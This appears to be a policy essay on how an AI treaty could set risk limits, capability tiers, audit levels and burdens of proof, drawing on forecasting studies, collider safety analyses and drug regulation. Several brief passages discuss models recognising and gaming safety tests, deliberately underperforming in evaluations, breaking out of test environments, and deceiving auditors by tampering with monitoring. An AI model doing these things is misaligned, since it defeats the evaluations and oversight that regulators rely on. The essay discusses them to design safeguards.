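In a forecasting tournament in the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute found large differences between specialists and generalist forecasters over threats to humanity. To find out why, it brought together 22 people in April and May 2023, 11 of them worried about AI and 11 sceptical, to examine each other's reasons. The worried participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the worried group saw a 20% chance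 of AI causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) by 2100, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

Neither group changed its view significantly, according to Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024). The groups disagreed mainly about the long-term future of AI and about who should bear the burden of proof. If each side expects the other to prove its case, inconclusive evidence won't change either side's view.

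The institute recruited people because they disagreed, so the gap between their estimates does not show how far apart experts are in general. The estimates also predate several generations of models. But an international body could easily appoint reviewers from both camps. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the sceptics' figure is about one in 13,000 every five years, and the worried group's is about one in 70. Under a hypothetical limit of one in 10,000 over five years, the sceptics would find the combined risk from all AI development just low enough to accept, while the worried group would find it more than 100 times too high.

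New evidence may not settle the two groups' disagreement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, in which experts start from their own estimates and revise them as test results arrive. Suppose both groups agree that a worrying result is ten times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. The worried group's estimate rises from 20% to 71%, and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 1.2%. An equally strong reassuring result would instead lower the estimates to 2.4% and 0.012%. Either way, the worried group's odds remain about 200 times the sceptics'. The groups could still agree on a decision if the evidence pushed both estimates below the limit, but to bring the worried group from 20% down to one in 10,000, the evidence would have to be about 2,500 times as likely if AI were safe as if it were heading for catastrophe.

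### Reasons to want a number anyway

AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which specify the capabilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed using risk limits to help set these thresholds. A regulator would first set the highest acceptable probability of a particular harm. Experts would then work out how AI could cause that harm, and at what level of capability the risk would exceed the limit.

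Suppose a treaty allows a model to add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that cuts off a major city's power. Experts estimate that a model that completes 40% of a set of attack exercises would add one in 50,000, and that a model that completes 60% would add one in 5,000. The score at which a model reaches the limit then lies between 40% and 60%, and reviewers can test each new model on the exercises without estimating the risk again. But if the experts' estimates are ten times too low, a model that completes only 40% adds one in 5,000, twice the limit, and reviewers could not tell this from the exercises.

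Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in stating the limit as a number. Expected deaths or losses provide a common unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a regulator is less likely to accidentally treat one more strictly than the other. A limit set in advance also prevents a company from declaring the risk acceptable after seeing the estimate. A number is also easier to challenge than an adjective, because a member who doubts "one in 50,000" can ask which assumption produced it.

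Koessler and colleagues object to relying on risk limits mainly because the estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The information needed for an estimate is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, risk limits should inform decisions and capability thresholds but not determine them.

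The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute discussed risk thresholds with nuclear, aviation and AI specialists at the AI Action Summit in February 2025. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants saw difficulties in copying the limits used for reactors and aircraft, because frontier AI keeps changing, has many uses and has little accident history. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. It was, but nuclear engineers could estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and AI developers have no comparable list of parts to work from.

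Participants also warned that numbers can hide value judgments. A seemingly neutral limit on economic damage, for example, might give less weight to an attack that wiped out the savings of 10,000 people in a poor country than to one that closed a single factory in a rich country.

Two years after Koessler and colleagues' proposal, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still listed the link between acceptable risk and actual harm as unsolved. The paper found that companies' capability thresholds mainly reflect whether a model could cause harm, and often neglect how likely it is to do so. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts beyond human control, is particularly hard to quantify because no relevant historical data exist.

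*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to the objection that there are no objective probabilities for AI. It argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with experts' rough and contested estimates because nothing better exists. This is true of a training run, since approving or refusing it implies some view of the risk. But a treaty could require reviewers to estimate the risk without making the estimate binding.

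### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identified a problem that is worst for very small probabilities. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If the argument has a flaw, the risk could be anything. The total risk is therefore:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

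Suppose a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Reviewers think there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be one in 100 if it were. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs is therefore one in 100,000. Adding the chance that a catastrophe occurs even though the argument is sound, just under one in a billion, barely changes the total, which is about 10,000 times the claimed risk.

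| Claimed risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Lowering the claimed risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion makes almost no difference to the total. To reduce the total, an applicant has to make a flaw in the argument less likely, or show that the run would probably be safe even if the argument failed. When the claimed risk is high, as in the last row, the correction hardly matters.

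This limits what a standard of proof can achieve. If a reviewer is 95% sure that a safety case is sound, and the risk of catastrophe would be one in 100 if it were unsound, the total risk is at least one in 2,000, however small a risk the safety case claims. That is five times a hypothetical limit of one in 10,000.

The formula also shows that members could accept the same safety case and the same one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, but differ widely on how likely a catastrophe would be if the case were flawed. A reviewer who put that risk at 20%, the worried forecasters' figure, would get a total of one in 5,000, while one who used the sceptics' 0.12% would get about one in 830,000. The forecasters were estimating the risk from all AI by 2100, so these figures only illustrate how far apart reviewers might be.

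The chance of a flaw is easier to estimate, though still only roughly. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. A safety case for a frontier model might be even more likely to contain a serious flaw, because the people writing it have a financial interest in the conclusion and the science is less mature.

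### The particle colliders

Physicists had to assess a risk of catastrophe that they could not measure before they started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York, which smashes atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same matter. The counterargument was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. An influential analysis based on this argument put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

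Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that analysis. With a one-in-10,000 chance of an error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the claimed risk.

The argument did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, since anyone able to consider the question must live on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The flaw had therefore not concealed a danger, but the experts did not know that when they relied on the original argument.

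When CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider, the main fear was that it would create black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small adds practically nothing to the total risk, which depends almost entirely on the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

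The safety analysis that Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings used a better method. It gave no probability and relied on three arguments, each needed only if the one before it failed. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and the ones that cosmic rays create would already have destroyed the Earth if they could. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's lifetime, or the ones created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

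Ord and colleagues considered this much stronger than a single argument, but not conclusive. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept an average of 1,000 deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the total probability of disaster would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw were only one in 10,000, the probability of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to be confident of that. A physicist could reply that they had no good reason for a higher figure either. The LHC's safe operation since then doesn't settle the matter, because nobody would have survived a disaster to observe it.

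An AI developer could imitate the three-part argument by claiming that its model cannot carry out a major cyberattack, that safeguards would stop it if it could, and that monitoring would catch it if the safeguards failed. If each claim has a one-in-20 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in 8,000. But if all three depend on the same tests, and the model behaves well only because it recognises those tests, the chance that all three fail may still be about one in 20. The developer also lacks the physicists' best evidence, a natural record of comparable events going back billions of years.

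Critics might say the formula would prohibit everything, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is completely safe. Ord and colleagues answer that a pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Even the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% is more than a million times one in a billion.

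### Models that build an estimate from parts

Researchers have started to estimate AI risks by dividing them into smaller questions, much as nuclear engineers do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates an expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one launches per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. The paper then estimates how each factor would change as AI solved harder tasks in two sets of cybersecurity tests.

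Researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make estimates for one of nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Nine experts accepted. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range for each factor at each level of AI capability, then discussed their reasons and revised their answers. This took weeks or months for one risk model, so the researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts and make estimates for all nine risk models.

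For the ransomware model, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences grow when factors are multiplied together. If three factors are each 70% lower, their product is about 1/37 as large. In this model, the human experts' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

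The human experts were also less certain about more capable AI. A few of their estimates were so high that the average lay above the range containing the middle half of the estimates. A treaty with a risk limit would therefore have to specify whether the limit applies to the median or the average. Suppose there are ten equally credible estimates of the yearly damage from a model, nine of $10 million and one of $1 billion. The median is $10 million, but the average is $109 million. Under a limit of $50 million, reviewers who used the median would approve the model, and those who used the average would refuse it.

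Two of the nine models, covering espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, produced the odd result that the AI available in October 2025 reduced the expected damage. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI, which removed some of the very high values. An applicant could exploit a quirk like this if reviewers accepted the total without examining how the researchers had produced it.

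Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but they hope that publishing them will help experts identify where they disagree. The ransomware comparison suggests that it can. The human and simulated experts largely agreed about the chances of success, so research on how many criminals would use AI, and how often, might do more to reduce their disagreement.

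Cybercrime is also one of the easier risks to estimate. Criminals attack businesses every day, so researchers have some idea of how much damage they do without AI, even though victims hide many attacks and little is known about failed ones. Researchers have no such baseline for an AI system escaping human control.

### What states could agree on instead

States that cannot agree on a probability might agree on a procedure for producing one. The treaty would fix who sits on a panel of experts, what question they answer and how to combine their answers. These choices can decide the result. Suppose worried experts put the probability at 20% and sceptics put it at 0.12%. The ordinary average of the two estimates is about 10%, but the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high values, is about 1.5%. A panel of six worried experts and five sceptics would have a median of 20%, and replacing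 one worried expert with a sceptic would lower it to 0.12%.

The wording of the question can matter even more. In a survey that the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage, and 750,000 times lower when they were asked for a "1 in X" chance. An agreed procedure would prevent members from changing the method after seeing the answer. But they would have to accept a number that might depend more on the appointments and the questionnaire than on the evidence, and they would probably fight over the appointments.

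States could also limit things that reviewers can count, such as how often AI agents break out of tests or how many attack exercises a model completes. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, and Ord and colleagues suggest checking estimates of rare accidents against smaller, more frequent ones. Suppose an applicant estimates the yearly risk of catastrophe at one in 10,000, and assumes that one breakout in 100 causes serious damage and that one in 100 of those leads to a catastrophe. Its estimate then implies one breakout a year. If reviewers count 12 in a year, the estimate is 12 times too low, unless breakouts are less likely to lead to catastrophe than the applicant assumed.

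Members could agree on such counts without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe by 2100. But they would lose protection against a danger that arrives without smaller incidents first, and a company that reported every incident could look worse than one that concealed them. Members would also still have to guess how likely a breakout is to lead to a catastrophe.

Members could also require a safety case with a safety margin instead of a numerical probability, as the EU's Code does for companies' own criteria. This would let reviewers consider evidence that is hard to quantify, such as the quality of a company's security. Ziosi and colleagues point out that safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and that they cannot rule out unknown risks. Reviewers might therefore trust a well-written safety case more than they should. Without numbers,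 they also could not add risks together. They can calculate that five dangers with a one-in-20,000 chance each add up to about one in 4,000, but not what five "low" risks add up to. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies tend to judge each risk separately in their safety frameworks and often have no rule for the total.

Reviewers might reach the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose a developer agrees to pause after each doubling of computing power and to keep the model in a guarded facility. A precautionary reviewer approves because each step is small, a cost-benefit reviewer because the pauses cost little, and a security-driven reviewer because rivals cannot steal the model. None of them has to state a probability. This may be the easiest agreement to reach, but it gives little guidance for the next case. If another developer proposes a single eightfold increase with better security,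 neither the developer nor the reviewers can predict the result from the first decision. If the reviewers refused, the developer would not know which objection to address.

Limits on things reviewers can count are probably the best starting point for a binding rule. A treaty could also require each reviewer to publish the three estimates in Ord and colleagues' formula, without using the total to decide the application. Members would then know whether they disagree about the claimed risk, the chance of a flaw, or the risk if a flaw exists. Better tests and independent checks could narrow the first two disagreements, but probably not the third.

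## Raising the standard with a model's capability

Members that cannot agree on one standard of proof might still agree to require more proof for models that could do more harm. Light requirements for models that can do little harm would let a state that weighs costs against benefits avoid slowing down most applications, while a precautionary state would get a demanding test for the few models it fears most.

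Raising the standard with a model's capability also saves money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) loosely estimates that a light outside audit of an AI developer costs $300,000 to $600,000, a more extensive one $1 million or more, and the most thorough kinds several million dollars a year. Suppose that 80 of 100 applications need a light audit at $450,000, 15 need a more extensive one at $1 million, and 5 need a thorough one at $5 million. The total would be $76 million, compared with $500 million if all 100 got the thorough audit.

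Engineers already grade safety requirements like this. The industrial standard IEC 61508 sorts safety systems, such as an emergency shutdown, into levels by how much risk they have to remove. Aviation authorities require more checking of software that could crash an aircraft if it failed than of software that would only inconvenience the crew. But an engineer knows what a shutdown system is for before building it, whereas reviewers would have to assign a planned model to a level before anyone was sure where it belonged.

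### What should rise with the tier

The burden of proof on the applicant, the confidence reviewers need, and the independence of the evidence can each rise from one capability tier to the next. They don't have to rise together, and raising one carelessly can weaken the standard.

When reviewers must prove that a run exceeds the risk limit, raising the required confidence from 75% to 95% means that they approve any run with more than a 5% chance of being within the limit, instead of more than 25%. Raising the required confidence with each capability tier would therefore make approval easier as models became more dangerous. A higher required confidence makes approval harder only if the applicant must prove that the run is within the limit.

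For independence, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how far outsiders can trust an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is. For example, an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | When feasible (January 2026 forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing the model from outside | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides | Already |
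| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with surprise inspections and hardware checks | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

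The rules on who can carry out an audit also tighten. A single team with ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures can carry out an AAL-1 audit, but at AAL-3 someone other than the company must pay the auditors. From AAL-2 upwards, Brundage and colleagues also expect cooling-off periods, which restrict moves between a company and its assessors. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot whose protocols include such periods. The assessors work on site, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four outside organisations involved as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

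How independent a member wants an audit to be will depend on whom it distrusts as well as on what the model can do. Brundage and colleagues think that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high, and suggest that countries such as the United States and China might need AAL-4 to verify each other's compliance. Allies might accept an AAL-2 audit of a model for which rivals would insist on AAL-4. Setting the level by capability alone would not account for this difference, so a treaty might have to let members ask for more independent evidence about a rival's laboratory than about an ally's.

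### Ladders on paper and in use

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposed an international regime with four tiers, the lower three based on Anthropic's classification. Developers of the least capable models would have no duties. In the next tier, developers would register a training run, and national authorities would audit the model before release.

The third tier starts at 10²⁶ computing operations and covers models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The developer's national authority would have to approve a safety plan before training. Before release, the authorities of every country where people could use the model would have to approve an assessment showing that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level. In the top tier, which starts at 10²⁷ operations, an international agency would approve the training plan and later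 certify a formal proof that the model was controllable, aligned with human values and robust to misuse.

For more capable models, the scheme requires stricter kinds of evidence and more senior decision-makers, but it doesn't specify how confident the authorities must be that the risk is below the authorised level. It also requires the strictest evidence late. Even in the top tier, a developer needs only an approved plan to start training, and doesn't have to provide the proof, which nobody currently knows how to produce, until it seeks release. A company could therefore spend billions on a model it could never release, and the model might still escape or cause harm inside the company. A treaty about training would have to require some of that evidence earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise divides its safeguards by stage, with containment during research, alignment tests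 and monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse on release.

Some developers also set their own capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies and found such thresholds in nine. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels. A "High" model significantly increases existing dangers, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems, and needs strong safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of danger, so it also needs safeguards during development. The framework does not specify the safeguards for a Critical model, and it requires OpenAI to halt further development of one until the company has specified them.

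Anthropic similarly left AI Safety Level 4 and above largely undefined, though it had defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and has applied level 3 safeguards to some models since May 2025. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its policy, it explained that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the higher levels' requirements. It thought that defining those levels to make compliance easy would defeat their purpose, so it instead separated what it would do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

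So both companies approached their upper levels before they had settled what those levels required. If a treaty left its top tier blank, members would have to negotiate its requirements while an applicant with an expensive project waited. But if the drafters filled it in early, they would know less about the models it was meant to cover.

### When doubt is enough

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

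OpenAI acted before it had proof. It paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its reasoning for dangerous actions. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its highest tier. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did much better than its predecessor on that test and also used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Two days after the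 designation, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release with stronger protections.

Stricter controls were therefore in place 25 days before the designation. If OpenAI had waited until it was convinced, Astra would have spent those weeks under rules written for a weaker model. But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, classified the model and judged its own safeguards good enough. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the rewrite, but a treaty should not let a looser tier take effect for a run already under review.

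Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would put almost every model in the top tier, because reviewers can rarely rule anything out completely. The rule needs a cut-off, which members could derive from how bad each of the two mistakes would be, as they would for approval itself. Suppose they set it at a 5% chance that the model belongs in the top tier. Consider a model with a 5% chance of belonging in the lowest tier, 65% in the middle and 30% at the top. Reviewers who chose the most likely tier would put it in the middle, but under the doubt rule they would put it at the top until the applicant brought the 30% down to 5%.

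Many models may fall into this uncertain region, which Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but found that uncertain evidence was a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to act. Under a treaty with a doubt rule, it would not have to argue for action each time, because members would have agreed in advance what to do when the evidence was ambiguous.

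Reviewers could take a milder approach by keeping a doubtful model in its tier but requiring the most important piece of evidence from the tier above. Anthropic (2026) did much the same in February 2026, when it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It left the model in the lower category and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the analysis of misaligned goals that its policy requires once a model crosses the threshold. This approach would be easier for the applicant but would not shift the burden of persuasion.

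### A worked ladder

The hypothetical ladder below sets the same risk limit for all three tiers. Reviewers put a model in the highest tier they think it has more than a 5% chance of reaching. Before training, they have to rely on forecasts, as OpenAI's framework does when it calls for extra caution with models the company expects to become Critical.

| Tier | What the model might do | Burden of persuasion | Confidence required | Evidence | Approve if the chance of being within the limit is |
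|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give attackers minor help | Reviewers | 75% | Developer's tests and an AAL-1 audit | above 25% |
| 2 | Make known kinds of serious attack much easier | Applicant | 75% | Safety case and an AAL-2 audit | at least 75% |
| 3 | Create a new kind of danger | Applicant | 95% | Safety case, an AAL-3 audit and tests repeated by two members | at least 95% |

Reviewers place a model in Tier 1 only if they are at least 95% sure that it does not belong in a higher tier. Although Tier 1 looks lenient, the applicant has therefore already met a burden of proof about the model's abilities.

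If reviewers are 80% confident that a run is within the limit, they approve it in tiers 1 and 2 and refuse it in tier 3. Members who disagree about how much proof to require could accept these tiers and then repeat their argument over which tier a model belongs in. But that argument is narrower, and tests can sometimes settle it.

Tier 3 also requires an audit that may not be available yet. Until it is, the tier is in effect a ban. Members could allow a temporary substitute, such as an AAL-2 audit combined with approval for only a small first stage of training. A precautionary state would reasonably want the substitute to have an expiry date, since applicants would have little reason to help develop the better audit while the substitute was acceptable.

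### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Computing power is one of the few things that reviewers can know before training, but tiers based on it can hold a weaker model to a stricter standard than a stronger one. According to OpenAI's framework, advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities without as much training as before. If the line between two tiers were 10²⁶ operations, a model that used twice that amount and completed 35% of a set of cyberattack exercises would be in a stricter tier than a model that used half that amount and completed 55%.

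Reviewers would discover the problem if models below the compute threshold began to match models above it on the same tests. The remedy is to use compute only to determine which developers must notify the international body and have their models tested, and to assign the tier based on the test results. Reviewers would start from a forecast and test the model at agreed points during training.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). It suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as another measure of capability, to be combined with other tests. It regards perplexity as the closest thing to an IQ score for models. Reviewers could track perplexity during training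 and notice if it was improving faster than the applicant had forecast. But perplexity is an indirect guide to any particular danger, because two models could predict text equally well even if only one had later been trained to break into computers.

### Models that stop just short of a line

A developer gains time by staying in a lower tier, because AAL-1 audits typically take a few weeks and AAL-2 audits take months. The delay could matter more to a frontier developer than the extra fee.

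A cluster of results just below the line between two tiers would be a warning. If the scores of 20 models were spread evenly between 40% and 80%, two or three would fall between 55% and 60%. If nine did, and the line was at 60%, chance would be unlikely to explain it. The developers might be testing half-heartedly, or they might have stopped short of the line because they were not ready to meet the next tier's requirements, as the tiers are meant to make them do. Reviewers could tell which by testing some of the models themselves.

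A safety margin on test scores, like the one in the EU's Code, would catch some of these models, but margins are hard to set correctly. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer for growth in scale, and the company later acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. The company's methods did not let it predict confidently enough how a model's abilities would grow.

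Several small updates can also together push a model past a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework ordinarily requires no new safety measures when the company adapts a model that was below High, unless there is reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly. Suppose a treaty required a new test only after a gain of 10 points, and each update added 3. No single update would trigger a test, but four would add 12 points. The treaty should therefore measure gains from the last full test, not the last update.

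### Abilities discovered after classification

Testers can underestimate a model by not trying hard enough. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Extra attempts alone can make a large difference, since a model that solves a task on 20% of single attempts has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. OpenAI's framework treats any one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model may be deliberately underperforming, the framework calls for a better method of testing or a cautious upper estimate.

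The clearest sign that a model is in the wrong tier is that someone gets it to do something its tier assumes it cannot do. A less obvious sign is that an old model's score rises when testers use newer methods. Brundage and colleagues point out that a new tool or a relaxed filter can also change the risk even if the model stays the same, and they recommend that audit findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold.

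A classification should lapse in the same way, and a model that moves up a tier should have to meet the new requirements within a fixed time or be withdrawn. This cannot work if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, because nobody can recall them. Members could therefore require the chance of misclassification to be well below 5% before a developer may publish weights.

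### Members who see different tiers

Companies already rate the same danger differently. In the policies that METR compared, Microsoft rates a model as critical if it makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to make and use a known biological weapon. OpenAI rates helping novices create known biological threats as only High. To reach its Critical level, a model must either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process for a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. Two delegations could therefore agree on a ladder with a "critical" tier but disagree about which models belong in it.

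Before the treaty took effect, members could test whether reviewers in different states would sort models the same way by giving them all the same set of invented applications for approval. If the reviewers sorted them differently, the definitions would need more detail, preferably with examples of models on each side of a threshold.

Reviewers would still sometimes disagree about a model's tier, so the treaty would need a rule for settling these disagreements. If any one reviewer could move a model up a tier, adding reviewers would increase false alarms. With ten reviewers, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly placing a harmless model in the top tier, about 40% of harmless models would end up there. Requiring two reviewers to agree would reduce this to about 9%. These figures are only a guide, because reviewers who relied on the same faulty test would tend to make the same mistakes.

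Two reviewers could still move a rival's model to a higher tier to delay it. To make this harder, the treaty could require them to name the ability they suspect and propose a test that would change their minds. The model would stay in the higher tier until an independent team had run the test, and move down if the test did not find the ability. A model that does not exist yet can't be tested, so the applicant would have to seek approval under tier 3 for a first stage of training, and could ask for a lower tier only after pausing training so that the model could be tested.

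## Deciding whether forgone benefits and rival developers count

An applicant whose training run exceeds the risk limit can still argue that refusing it would be worse. It might say that the model would save lives and create wealth by speeding up medical research, or that refusal would let a less careful rival build a similar model first. Applicants will often make both arguments, but reviewers need evidence about what the applicant's model would do to judge the first, and evidence about what rivals would do to judge the second.

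Technical standards differ on whether benefits count. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, defines risk broadly enough to include opportunities, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, considers only harm. Treaty drafters who borrowed either definition could decide whether benefits count without any delegation noticing.

### What stricter drug approval cost

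Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared the drugs introduced in the United States before and after 1962, when the law began to require proof that a drug works. Companies launched an average of 41.5 new compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors to build a statistical model of the earlier launches, then used it to estimate what would have happened under the old law. The model predicted about 41 new compounds a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the new law.

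Peltzman concluded that most of the new drugs lost because of the law would have been useful. He estimated that patients lost benefits worth $300 million to $400 million a year, plus $50 million from weaker price competition. They saved much less by avoiding ineffective drugs, even on assumptions that favoured the law. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. He thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect.

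A standard of proof for AI could also work like a quota if reviewers cannot tell which uncertain applications are dangerous. A stricter standard would then reduce the number of runs without making the remaining ones much safer on average. But Peltzman's own data suggest that the FDA did somewhat better than a quota. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he classed 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as possibly ineffective, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70.

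Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that Peltzman attributed to the law everything his model could not explain. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, had prompted the law but may also have made doctors and companies more cautious. Companies might also have been running out of easy discoveries. To separate these causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where regulation had tightened less. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States. They attributed more than a third of the increase in the cost of a new American drug to regulation. The law therefore probably hindered drug development substantially, though less than Peltzman claimed.

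Peltzman's paper also left out drug safety. His longer study compared the harm from occasional disasters like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, calls that comparison highly speculative, because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented. An AI treaty would mostly concern rare disasters, so its drafters can learn less from the paper than from the safety comparison, even though the paper rests on better data.

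Seidman also describes how the FDA answered Peltzman at Senate hearings in 1973. An official testified that Americans were not missing any significant drug known to be safe and effective. Since the FDA decided what counted as "known", this was almost true by definition. An AI body could as easily claim that it had never refused a run known to be safe. Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name a valuable drug that Americans could not get. Peltzman had mentioned two British heart drugs. One of them, practolol, turned out to be a poor example, because its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s after it had damaged some patients' eyes.

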